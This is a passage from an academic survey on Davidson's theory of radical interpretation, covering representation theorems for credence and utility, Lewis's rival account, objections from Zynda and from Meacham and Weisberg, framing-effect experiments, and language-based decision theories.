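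Davidson accepts that interpreters have only their own standards to work with. He compares interpretation to measurement, because the interpreter keeps track of Anna's beliefs by matching her sentences with his own, just as someone keeps track of lengths by assigning numbers to them. But everybody agrees about the numbers, whereas an interpreter who asks others to check his standards of rationality must use those same standards to understand their answers. Davidson sees this as perhaps the most important difference between his theory and natural science.

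### When two assignments disagree about evidence

By Bolker's uniqueness theorem, the interpreter can generally choose among many assignments of credences and utilities. The choice hardly affects the best observation sentences. A credence of 1 is the same on every assignment. If Anna's best and worst prospects are equally far in utility from the tautology, no alternative assignment can more than double a credence, so a credence of 0.01 stays below 0.02. Anna will be nearly certain of the coffee sentence when the coffee is ready, whichever assignment the interpreter uses.

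Conditional credences are less secure. The same transformation that made independent sentences dependent can turn evidence *for* a sentence into evidence *against* it. Suppose the interpreter knows which sentence means that Ben will visit. Another sentence, R, is about someone else's visit, and he wants to know whose. Anna would like exactly one of the two to come. Both assignments below fit her preferences if all her utilities under the assignment P, U are above −2.

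| Who comes | P | U | P′ | U′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both | 0.3 | −1 | 0.15 | −2 |
| only Ben | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.35 | 0.86 |
| only the other person | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.35 | 0.86 |
| neither | 0.3 | −1 | 0.15 | −2 |

Anna's credence in R is 0.5 on both assignments, but her credence in R given that Ben comes is 0.6 on P and 0.3 on P′. If the interpreter uses P, he may conclude that R is about Ben's wife, who usually travels with him, rather than about a former friend who avoids him, as he may conclude if he uses P′.

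Watching Anna learn that Ben is coming wouldn't show which assignment is hers. Her credence in R would change to 0.6 or 0.3, depending on the assignment, but on both she would most like Ben to come alone and least like both to come. More generally, if two assignments fit her preferences before she learns something and she conditionalizes, both still fit afterwards.

The strength of Anna's other desires limits the problem. If she considers anything at least six times as bad as having both visitors, measured from the tautology, then *c* in Bolker's formula must be less than 1/6. On every remaining assignment, Ben's visit is evidence for R. Most people fear some things far more than having both visitors, so the interpreter can probably rely on evidential connections as strong as this one. A small change in *c* can still reverse a weak connection.

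Davidson was not troubled by indeterminacy in interpretation. He thought that an interpreter could, within limits, change the meanings he assigned if he adjusted the beliefs to compensate, and that this mattered no more than the choice between grams and ounces. The comparison works only if there is no further fact about what Anna thinks. Switching from grams to ounces never changes which of two parcels is heavier, but switching from P to P′ changes whether Ben's visit makes the other one more likely. If Anna does expect the two to travel together, P′ is wrong about her. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson note that earlier critics also doubted whether the indeterminacy in Davidson's theory is as superficial as he suggests.

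### Lewis's alternative

David Lewis's *Radical Interpretation* (1974) starts from physical facts about a person rather than her attitudes to sentences. As Hattiangadi and Stefánsson describe it, his interpreter knows all of these facts, including how her surroundings affect the states of her body and how those states dispose her to move.

Lewis thought that common sense contains a theory of the mind, made up of platitudes such as "injury typically causes pain" and "pain typically causes aversion". These platitudes describe the role of each mental state, and in his view a physical state that plays the role *is* that mental state. If rain typically causes a certain state in Anna, and that state makes her take an umbrella if she wants to stay dry, then it is a good candidate for the belief that it is raining.

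Lewis's interpreter assigns propositions, understood as sets of possible worlds, directly to the subject's beliefs and desires. A *rationalization principle* requires him to attribute beliefs and desires that make her behavior maximize expected utility. A principle of charity requires the beliefs to be reasonable given her evidence. The interpreter turns to her language only afterwards, because Lewis explains linguistic conventions in terms of what speakers believe.

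On this approach a dog can have beliefs, and nobody has to recognise a preference between two sentences before understanding them. But the interpreter needs to know Anna's preferences between propositions, and Lewis suggested getting them from her "raw behaviour". This brings back the problem of the mayor who is also her neighbour. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson think Davidson took this difficulty much more seriously than Lewis did. They add that charity can't solve it at the outset, because to say what Anna should reasonably believe, the interpreter has to know her evidence and how likely she thought various things before she got it.

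They also mention an objection by the philosopher Robert Williams. The facts available to Lewis's interpreter seem to allow a "bubble" interpretation, on which Anna gives very low credence to events outside her immediate surroundings and doesn't care about them. This interpretation is plainly false, but it would explain her movements as well as the correct one.

In such cases, Lewis allowed indeterminacy where the person is confused, as a compulsive thief may be about what he wants. He took any worse indeterminacy to show that nobody had yet found all the constraints on interpretation. Davidson was more willing to accept that there may be no fact of the matter.

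### Hattiangadi and Stefánsson's trilemma

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson ask whether an interpreter can deduce a person's attitudes from the physical facts with the help of a representation theorem. They require the facts and the principles of interpretation to rule out every false account of the person, and they require the interpreter to start without using any information about the content of the person's attitudes. They argue that every existing theorem leaves the person's beliefs undetermined, doesn't apply to ordinary people, or needs evidence that the interpreter can't get.

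In Jeffrey's theory, a person's preferences do not always determine a unique set of credences. For example, Anna's preferences may fit both an assignment that gives her a credence of 0.6 in one sentence and 0.4 in another, and an assignment that reverses these. If she holds true whatever she thinks more likely than not, she holds a different sentence true on each assignment. An interpreter who tries to make as many as possible of the sentences she holds true come out true will interpret her differently depending on which assignment he starts from.

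Such a case arises when a sentence and its negation have these credences and utilities of −2/3 and 1, because the transformation with *c* = ½ then exchanges the two credences. But Hattiangadi and Stefánsson go too far in claiming that the interpreter can never tell which of two logically independent propositions an agent thinks more likely, unless she gives them almost no credence or is almost neutral about them. They consider someone who compares having a successful career and snow in London with having a successful career and snow in Copenhagen. If she cares about her career and not about snow, she ranks the two equally. The ratio of their credences is then the same on every assignment, so the interpreter can tell which she thinks more likely.

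Savage's theory can yield unique credences, but it requires preferences about acts that have the same consequence whatever happens. Haim Gaifman and Yang Liu reduced the number of such acts required to two. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson reply that even two are too many, because such an act would have to produce the same consequence whether a meteorite soon kills everyone or humanity survives for another 200,000 years. If having beliefs required preferences about such acts, it is doubtful that anyone would have beliefs.

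Extra evidence can also make credences unique, but the interpreter may be unable to get it. Joyce's comparative beliefs do not follow from preferences, so an interpreter who knows only Anna's preferences can't tell which comparative beliefs she has. Preferences between Bradley's conditionals are hard to test by behavior. A host can offer Anna a choice between chicken with white wine and beef with beer, but her choice of meal doesn't reveal whether she would rather learn that *if* there is chicken there will be white wine, or that *if* there is beef there will be beer. Davidson's interpreter could show her the two sentences instead, but couldn't identify "if" by the method used to find "not both", because that method identifies only truth-functional connectives and "if" is not truth-functional on Bradley's account.

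These objections count more heavily against Lewis than against Davidson. Lewis wanted to derive the mental facts from the physical ones, whereas Davidson required only evidence that doesn't presuppose what the sentences mean. Davidson could therefore add Joyce's comparative beliefs to the evidence, even if they aren't physical facts, as long as an interpreter could detect them.

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson consider the prospects for a successful theorem bleak, though they don't claim to have shown that none could succeed. Williams has proposed a further constraint, that the interpreter should choose the beliefs and desires that make a person most responsive to reasons. Hattiangadi replied in 2020 that this still leaves the person's beliefs and desires underdetermined.

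### Different numbers for the same preferences

In the bridge example, Anna's credence that the bridge would open on time was 0.7, because a week in Paris (utility 7) was as good to her as a gamble that gave her Venice (10) if the bridge opened on time and her desk (0) if it didn't. Even if her preferences fit only one set of probabilities, they also fit degrees of belief that are not probabilities, as Zynda (2000) showed in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*.

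In his example, degrees of belief run from 1 to 10. One multiplies each probability by 9 and adds 1, so Anna believes to degree 7.3 that the bridge will open on time and to degree 3.7 that it won't. These add up to 11, although certainty is only 10. To calculate the value of a gamble, one subtracts 1 from each degree of belief before multiplying it by the utility of the prize. The gamble on the bridge is then worth 6.3 × 10 + 2.7 × 0 = 63, and the week in Paris is worth 9 × 7 = 63. Anna is still indifferent between them, and all her other preferences stay the same. The method also works for Jeffrey's averaging formula, if one subtracts 1 from each degree of belief first.

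An undated draft, *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, adds further examples and asks which are genuine alternatives. Here is how they apply to the bridge.

| Representation | On time | Late | How to value a gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary probabilities | 0.7 | 0.3 | multiply each credence by a utility and add |
| Zynda's scale | 7.3 | 3.7 | subtract 1 from each credence first |
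| powers of 10 | 5.0 | 2.0 | raise each credence to the power of the utility and multiply |
| caution | 0.84 | 0.55 | square the credence in getting the better prize |
| prizes that vary in value | 0.5 | 0.5 | count each prize at 1.4 times its value if the bridge is on time and 0.6 times if it is late |

Someone who thinks a credence is literally a number in Anna's head sees all five as competing theories of her mind. A *constructivist*, who thinks credences only summarise preferences, sees all five as the same theory. The draft defends an intermediate position, *structural realism*. On this view, the first three rows describe the same state of mind in different notation, as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperature, and the last two describe different states of mind.

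This seems right for the purposes of interpretation. An interpreter who used Zynda's scale could translate every statement about Anna's beliefs into one about probabilities, and would assign the same meanings to her words. In the last row, however, Anna thinks the bridge is as likely to be late as on time, and everything she might win is worth more to her if the bridge is on time. A friend who wanted to know whether she expected a delay would care a great deal whether this description was true.

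Zynda concluded that someone who can be represented as having probabilities does not necessarily have them. Showing that she really does would take further arguments, for instance that this is the simplest account of her. Simplicity is a reasonable ground for preferring the ordinary scale to Zynda's, but a much weaker one for deciding whether Anna is cautious.

### Having credences and being representable as having them

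Meacham and Weisberg develop the more general objection that a representation may not be true in *Rejecting Representationalism*, a draft of their 2011 article *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*. A bank machine can be represented as a human teller with a tireless work ethic, but it isn't one. They also imagine that Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility, and that his beliefs and desires are then replaced with those of his enemy Moriarty while his preferences stay the same. The theorem would still assign Holmes his old credences and utilities, although he no longer has them.

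A defender of Davidson can deny that this story makes sense. If Holmes has the same preferences as before, and they still change in the same way when he finds a clue, it is hard to see what it would mean for him to have Moriarty's beliefs.

Meacham and Weisberg reply that beliefs also influence fear, anger and memory, among many other things, so it seems arbitrary to define them by their connection with preference alone. If Holmes had Moriarty's beliefs, he might be afraid of different people. Davidson partly anticipated this when he asked, but did not settle, whether a theory of interpretation should include intention, perception and the emotions as well as belief, value and meaning. An interpreter who could tell when Anna was surprised would have a further clue to her credences, and perhaps a way to choose between P and P′.

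Meacham and Weisberg also object to settling the matter by definition. If we stipulate that "credence" means the number the theorem assigns, then everyone who has credences automatically maximises expected utility, and advising people to do so is pointless. The claim that these numbers describe what we ordinarily call belief and desire, however, needs evidence.

### People who break the constraints

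The evidence is discouraging. Meacham and Weisberg observe that many people would drive across town to pay $40 for groceries instead of $50, but not to pay $2,285 for a computer instead of $2,295. The drive and the $10 saving are the same. An interpreter who tried to work out whether such a person values $10 more than an hour in traffic would get two answers. He could make her choices consistent by supposing that she enjoys a bargain on groceries more than one on computers. But if he adds such a desire whenever her choices conflict, "utility" becomes a name for whatever moves her to act, including impulses that she regards as obstacles to getting what she wants.

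They also cite experiments by the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic in which people reliably reversed their preferences between two bets, depending on whether they chose between them or put a price on each. This suggests that preferences are often not even transitive, and so that ordinary people also break the Bolker-Jeffrey constraints, which Hattiangadi and Stefánsson treat as minimal.

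Saying that people satisfy the constraints approximately doesn't help much because, as Meacham and Weisberg point out, other theories predict people's choices better and are no more complicated in kind. One example is prospect theory, developed by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. But an interpreter can't simply adopt prospect theory. As Hattiangadi and Stefánsson explain, it assigns "decision weights" to outcomes, and a person's choices don't determine the credences behind those weights. The theory also assumes that people simplify a problem before they decide, and an interpreter would have to ask them how they simplified it.

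Elliott's theorem for frequently irrational agents is a more direct response. It allows a person to make logical mistakes, to have credences that violate the laws of probability and to break the rule of expected utility in most of her choices. She has to follow the rule only for a limited class of gambles. The theorem derives her credences and utilities from those gambles, so the grocery shopper can still have both. But Davidson's interpreter can't use the theorem at the start, because he doesn't yet know which of Anna's sentences describe gambles. He would also lose the condition that equivalent sentences rank equally, which he used to find her word for "not".

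Davidson had no theorem for irrational agents and relied on charity in applying his theory to real people. He admitted that the theory can't explain irrationality, such as why someone acts against her own better judgment. If the interpreter finds that Anna prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea, he has to decide which of the three preferences to treat as a slip. Decision theory doesn't determine which, and the credences he attributes to her may depend on his choice.

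### The official story and everyday understanding

The linguist Noam Chomsky and the philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that neither linguists nor children proceed as Davidson's interpreter does. A linguist studying a new language uses everything she knows about other languages, and a child, in Chomsky's view, is born with much of the structure of grammar. Chomsky and Fodor asked why anyone would forgo this information.

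Davidson replied in 1995 that he had never meant to describe either of them. The three-stage procedure is only his official account. On his unofficial one, people rely on their assumptions about each other and need skill as interpreters mainly when one of these assumptions proves false. A traveller who sees a woman at a market stall point to some bread and hold up two fingers assumes that she wants two loaves, without calculating her credences. He thinks again if she looks annoyed when she gets them.

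Davidson offered the official story as an informal proof that his theory is adequate, meaning that evidence that assumes nothing about content could be enough to interpret someone. He compared it to Ramsey's account of how simple preferences yield credences and utilities, which doesn't describe how anyone guesses what a friend believes. He argued that if it is possible to interpret someone from such evidence, the constraints that make it possible may reveal something important about thought and language.

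This answers Chomsky and Fodor, because a proof that something is possible doesn't have to describe how people normally do it. But it also means that the ease with which people understand each other doesn't support the theory. People may manage this only because they start with so many assumptions, including some that no one could work out from preferences between sentences.

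## 1981 to today: theories and experiments in which options are descriptions

Tversky and Kahneman (1981) showed in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* that a person's preference can depend on which of two descriptions of the same thing she is given. People usually assume that either description will work equally well for asking someone what she wants.

### The disease problem

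The two psychologists gave short questionnaires to students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia. In one question, the students had to choose between two programs to fight an unusual disease that threatened to kill 600 Americans. One group read descriptions of the programs in terms of lives saved, and another read descriptions in terms of lives lost.

| Group | Sure program | Risky program |
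|---|---|---|
| 152 people | "200 people will be saved" (72% chose it) | 1/3 probability that 600 people will be saved, otherwise none (28%) |
| 155 people | "400 people will die" (22%) | 1/3 probability that nobody will die, otherwise 600 will (78%) |

The two sure programs have the same result, since 600 − 400 = 200, and so do the two risky ones. Each person saw only one wording, so nobody gave two conflicting answers. The risky program was chosen by 28% of the group that read the first wording and 78% of the group that read the second. If the groups were otherwise alike, at least half of these people would choose the sure program under the first wording and the risky one under the second.

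Tversky and Kahneman explained this with prospect theory. People who read "saved" tend to count gains from a starting point at which all 600 die, while people who read "die" tend to count losses from a starting point at which nobody does. Saving 600 people doesn't feel three times as good as saving 200, which favours the sure program. Losing 600 doesn't feel one and a half times as bad as losing 400, which favours the risky one.

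Later studies confirm the effect but generally find a smaller one. In *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic*, Rachev, Han and colleagues (2021) analysed answers from 88,181 people in 47 countries who joined an online survey through social media in the spring of 2020. They imagined the disease in their own countries. The odds of choosing the sure program were about 3.5 times as high with the first wording as with the second, compared with about 9 times in the original groups. A replication project before the pandemic found a ratio of about 3. Rachev and colleagues had predicted that stress would enlarge the effect, and people who reported more stress did show a slightly larger one.

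### One proposition or two sentences

These results are awkward for an observer who records preferences between propositions. If propositions are sets of possible worlds, "We will adopt a program that saves 200 of the 600" and "We will adopt a program under which 400 of the 600 die" express the same proposition. Someone who would answer as the majority did in both cases ranks that proposition both above and below the risky program, so no credences and utilities fit their preferences.

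An observer who records sentences sees two different strings. To discover that they are equivalent, he would have to know that the people whom the program doesn't save will die, and that 600 minus 200 is 400. The words "not", "and" and "or" don't establish either fact. Davidson's added condition requires indifference only between sentences that these connectives alone make equivalent, so someone who ranks the two sentences differently doesn't violate it. *A non-monotonic intensional framework for framing effects* (2014) similarly traces the conflict to the principle that equivalent descriptions are interchangeable, not to any axiom of expected utility theory.

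Averaging is less permissive. If Anna is certain that the two sentences are either both true or both false, they differ only in cases to which she gives zero credence, so she must rank them equally. If she ranks them differently, an interpreter who assumes that she satisfies averaging must conclude that she thinks one might be true without the other.

Sometimes he will be right. Anna may take "200 people will be saved" to mean that at least 200 will be, and "400 people will die" to mean that at least 400 will. Suppose the first sentence leads her to think the sure program has a one-in-five chance of saving 300 people and will otherwise save 200. The second leads her to think it has a one-in-five chance of saving only 100 and will otherwise save 200. She then expects the sure program to save 220 people on the first wording and 180 on the second, while the risky program offers an expected 200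 on both. If she values every life equally, she will choose as the majorities did and still be consistent.

DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, measured how much of the framing effect remains when the descriptions are complete. He gave 1,697 American adults four problems, about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. With the standard wordings, people chose the risky option 23.8% of the time when they read about gains and 47.5% when they read about losses. When the descriptions of both options included the good and bad parts of the result, as in "200 people will be saved and 400 people will not be saved", the figures were 25.0% and 34.9%.

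The gap shrank from almost 24 percentage points to 10, so the incomplete descriptions seem to matter a great deal, but "at least" can't easily explain the remaining gap. In DeKay's best-performing account, people respond to how good or bad each description sounds, and "400 people will not be saved" sounds less bad than "no people will be saved". An interpreter who insisted on consistency would have to explain the remaining gap by saying that people doubted whether the complete descriptions were equivalent, and it is hard to believe that so many did.

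Another of Tversky and Kahneman's problems makes this strategy look even more strained. They asked 150 people to make two choices together:

- a sure gain of $240, or a 25% chance to gain $1,000
- a sure loss of $750, or a 75% chance to lose $1,000

Of these people, 73% took the sure gain and the risky loss, and only 3% took the opposite pair. Yet the popular pair amounts to a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite pair has the same odds, but the win is $250 and the loss is $750, so it is better whether one wins or loses. When the researchers described the combined gambles this way to 86 other people, all of them chose the better one.

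The first group had all the figures. An interpreter could represent them as uncertain about the sum, but more probably they never worked it out. The Bolker-Jeffrey constraints can accommodate someone who doubts that two sentences are equivalent, but they have no separate way to represent someone who hasn't thought about the equivalence and would see it at once if she did.

### When the wording is evidence

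Some framing effects may be reasonable even when the hearer knows that the descriptions are equivalent. In *Framing Effects as Violations of Extensionality* (2009), Bourgeois-Gironde and Giraud argue that a person can have good reason to respond differently to two equivalent descriptions if a speaker's choice between them conveys relevant information. They take this idea from the psychologist Craig McKenzie and his colleagues, and formalise it first in Bolker-Jeffrey theory and then in theories that depart from expected utility. In an earlier working paper, *Accounting for Framing-Effects*, they say that a main reason for using Bolker-Jeffrey theory is that its preferences are about propositions.

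For example, Ben knows whether a surgeon is good, and Anna's credence that the surgeon is good is 1/2. Ben can tell Anna that nine of the surgeon's last ten patients recovered, or that one of the ten did not. Anna thinks he would choose the first wording with probability 0.8 if the surgeon is good and 0.4 if not. Her credence that the surgeon is good therefore rises to 0.4 / 0.6 = 2/3 if he chooses the first wording, and falls to 0.1 / 0.4 = 1/4 if he chooses the second.

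Suppose an operation has utility 10 for Anna if the surgeon is good and −2 if not. It is worth 6 to her after the first wording and 1 after the second. If another treatment is worth 4, she will choose the operation after the first wording and reject it after the second.

In each case Anna has learned both the surgeon's record and how Ben chose to describe it. Ben's descriptions differ, so she hasn't ranked one proposition in two ways. An observer who overlooks this difference will wrongly see a reversal. This defence therefore works even for someone who keeps propositions as the objects of preference.

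It also complicates one way of detecting which sentences Anna prefers true. An interpreter who watches her face when Ben gives her news sees her react both to what the sentence means and to Ben's choice of it, but Davidson needs only her reaction to the meaning. The interpreter could compare her reactions to the same sentence from several speakers, but he would have to assume that she doesn't read the same hint into all of them.

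The defence is plausible for the disease problem, where a student might take "saved" as a sign that the experimenter favours the program. It seems much less plausible for the pair of money choices, because nothing in their wording suggests that the worse combination is better.

### Ranking instructions

Decision theorists have also built theories in which the agent ranks pieces of language. Blume, Easley and Halpern (2009), in *Constructive Decision Theory*, point out that real options, such as buying 100 shares of IBM or leaving the money in the bank, don't come described in terms of Savage's states and outcomes. An experimenter who translates them into those terms tests two hypotheses together: that the subject obeys the theory, and that she understands the options as the experimenter does. Davidson had the same worry about his experiments at Stanford.

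In Blume and colleagues' theory, the agent ranks instructions. The language contains finitely many basic actions and finitely many yes-or-no sentences called *tests*. Further tests can be formed from these using "not" and "and". An instruction is either a basic action or has the form "if *t* then *a* else *b*", where *t* is a test and *a* and *b* are instructions. An example is "If the broker recommends IBM, buy IBM, else buy Google".

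The main condition is *cancellation*. Suppose Anna can get a book or a pen, and consider two lists of instructions.

| First list | Second list |
|---|---|
| If it rains, take the book, else the pen | Take the book |
| If it rains, take the pen, else the book | Take the pen |

Whether or not it rains, each list yields one book and one pen. So if Anna ranks the first instruction on the left at least as high as the first on the right, she must rank the second on the right at least as high as the second on the left. Otherwise she would find the left-hand list better overall, although both lists yield the same things. Cancellation extends this requirement to lists of any length and to every combination of answers to the tests.

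The condition is stronger than it looks, because it implies both that preferences are transitive and that the agent is indifferent between logically equivalent instructions, such as "if *t* then *a* else *b*" and "if not not *t* then *a* else *b*". Davidson had to add a similar requirement to the Bolker-Jeffrey constraints.

If a ranking satisfies cancellation, then by the theorem there are states, outcomes, credences and utilities such that the agent ranks instructions by expected utility. When she can compare all the instructions, the states can be the possible combinations of answers to the tests, so two tests give four states. When she can't, a slightly stronger form of cancellation guarantees a set of assignments of credences and utilities such that she ranks one instruction at least as high as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high under every assignment. The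 combinations of answers correspond to the atoms of a finite Lindenbaum algebra, so the theory avoids the problem of missing infinite disjunctions.

But a finite language leaves credences very uncertain. One of Blume and colleagues' examples has the same structure as Anna's choice between chocolates if it rains and chocolates if it doesn't. If she prefers the bet on rain, any credence in rain above one half fits her preference.

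Even that limit holds only if the chocolates are worth as much to Anna on a wet day as on a dry one. Because the theorem constructs the outcomes too, wet-day and dry-day chocolates can count as different prizes, and a credence of 0.3 in rain then also fits her preferences. Blume and colleagues acknowledge that an account in terms of beliefs and desires makes sense here only if something outside the theory justifies the choice of outcomes.

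The states may also go beyond what the agent can express. Suppose an investor ranks 100 shares of Google between $50,000 and nothing, and a modeller allows only those two amounts as outcomes. The theorem then requires one state in which the shares pay off and another in which they don't, even if the investor has no sentence for "Google is a good investment". A second investor who has that sentence can have the same representation, so the representation alone doesn't show which of them can express the idea.

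### Equivalences that the agent may not see

Because tests are sentences, the theory can describe framing effects. Blume and colleagues discuss an experiment on choices between lung cancer treatments that McNeil and others published in 1982. Some people read that of 100 patients who have surgery, 90 survive the postoperative period, 68 are alive after one year and 34 after five. For radiation the figures were 100, 77 and 22. Others read the corresponding numbers of deaths. In the first group 18% preferred radiation, compared with 44% in the second.

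In the theory, "90 of 100 live" and "10 of 100 die" are separate tests. The modeller treats them as equivalent only if the agent does, by including their equivalence in a list of sentences the agent takes for granted. An agent who doesn't see them as equivalent can rank surgery differently under the two descriptions without violating cancellation. Blume and colleagues suggest measuring the degree of framing by the agent's credence that one test is true and the other false. Davidson's interpreter would need the same quantity to make sense of the disease problem, though credences are less determinate in this theory than in Bolker's.

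They also consider agents who miss purely logical equivalences. In this version, a state can make any combination of tests true, even a sentence and its negation. The modeller limits the language to a finite list of tests and treats them as independent except where the agent assumes a connection between them. He no longer needs to know which word means "not", but he still has to recognise "if ... then ... else".

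This suggests a way of finding "not" that Davidson didn't consider. Suppose the interpreter has identified "if ... then ... else" and notices a word in Anna's language that turns any test *t* into another test, *t*\*. He can offer her pairs of instructions that differ only in what she gets if *t* and *t*\* are both true, and pairs that differ only in what she gets if neither is. If she is indifferent within each pair, whatever the prizes, she apparently thinks exactly one of the two tests is true. If this holds for every test, the word behaves like "not".

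The method also rejects "it is improbable that", a phrase that caused trouble for Davidson's test. Anna can think it possible that Ben will come even though his coming is improbable, so she will care what an instruction gives her in that case. But the interpreter must first work out which words mean "if ... then ... else", and Blume and colleagues assume that the modeller already knows this.

### Making a sentence true

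In *Language-based Decisions*, Bjorndahl and Halpern (2021) use sentences to describe the actions as well. Their agent ranks actions of the form *do*(φ) and conditional instructions built from them. *Do*(φ) means somehow making the sentence φ true. A policy-maker considering a $15 minimum wage compares *do*("the minimum wage is $15") with *do*("true"), which amounts to doing nothing.

This resembles preferring one sentence true rather than another, but the two attitudes treat disjunctions differently. Suppose a visit from Ben is worth 10 to Anna if he comes by train and 4 if he comes by bus, and her credences in the two are 0.4 and 0.2, respectively. In Jeffrey's theory, "Ben will come by train or bus" has utility (0.4 × 10 + 0.2 × 4) / 0.6 = 8. Bjorndahl and Halpern instead assume that, in any fully described circumstances, the agent acts as if she had in mind one way of making the sentence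 true. If Anna assumes that Ben will take the train unless there is a strike, making the disjunction true is worth 10 on a normal day and 4 on a strike day.

A *selection function* represents these assumptions. For each starting state and each sentence, it picks out the "closest" state in which the sentence is true, an idea that Bjorndahl and Halpern take from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's work on counterfactuals. They impose cancellation and three further conditions:

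- Making a sentence true only in circumstances where it is already true is exactly as good as doing nothing.
- In fully described circumstances, making a disjunction true is exactly as good as making a particular one of its parts true. The same part must also match any sentence that it implies and that implies the disjunction.
- Closeness is transitive. If one complete description is at least as close as a second, and the second is at least as close as a third, then the first is at least as close as the third.

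The second condition also makes the agent indifferent between making a sentence true and making a logically equivalent sentence true. She can still distinguish paying every citizen at least $15 an hour from requiring every employer to do so, if the language has a separate basic sentence for each.

The theorem constructs states, credences, utilities and a selection function from the ranking. States also serve as outcomes. Each one describes how things were before and after the action, so the utility of an outcome can depend on the circumstances in which the agent acted.

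Because of that feature, the proof works with any credences that give every complete description of the starting circumstances a positive value. The modeller can lower Anna's credence in rain and compensate by raising the utility of whatever she does on a wet day. Her credence in rain can therefore be anything strictly between 0 and 1, whatever her preferences.

The selection function is somewhat more informative. Suppose that in certain circumstances Anna ranks making "Ben will come by train or bus" true equally with making "Ben will come by train" true, but not with making "Ben will come by bus" true. The interpreter can conclude that she has the train in mind. If she doesn't care how Ben comes, the interpreter can't tell from her ranking which she has in mind.

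Bjorndahl and Halpern note that two people with the same credences and utilities may prefer different actions because they have different selection functions. They describe such people as interpreting the actions differently. But if one policy-maker expects a higher minimum wage to close businesses and another doesn't, most people would say that they have different beliefs about its effects. Davidson's interpreter would want to discover that difference too, and he couldn't learn it from the credences in this theory alone. *Sequential Language-based Decisions* (Bjorndahl and Halpern 2023) extends the approach to sequences of actions and proves another representation theorem.

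### What the observer has to know already

The language-based theories start from different evidence than Davidson's and answer a different question.

| | Davidson | Blume and colleagues | Bjorndahl and Halpern |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent ranks | sentences, by which she would rather have true | actions and "if ... then ... else" instructions | ways of making sentences true, and instructions built from them |
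| Conditions | Bolker-Jeffrey constraints and indifference between equivalent sentences | cancellation | cancellation and three conditions on closeness |
| The theory yields | the connectives, then credences and utilities, then meanings | states, outcomes, credences and utilities | states, credences, utilities and a selection function |
| The observer already knows | which strings are sentences and which of them she prefers true | the form of instructions and, in the standard version, the logic of tests | the form of instructions and the logic of the language |

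Blume and colleagues want to describe choice without assuming that the modeller and the agent divide the world in the same way. They succeed, but constructing states doesn't interpret the agent's sentences, so Davidson's interpreter would still need his third stage. He would also need firmer credences than these theorems provide.

Evidence from instructions is also harder to collect. To carry out "if *t* then *a* else *b*" for Anna, somebody has to find out whether *t* is true, and therefore has to understand it. If the interpreter leaves this to Anna, he can watch what she does but can't check that she followed the instruction. Conditional instructions can also be as absurd as some of Ramsey's gambles, although Blume and colleagues reduce this problem by requiring a ranking of only a chosen set of instructions. Davidson's interpreter doesn't have to carry anything out, but he still has to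 detect preferences between sentences.
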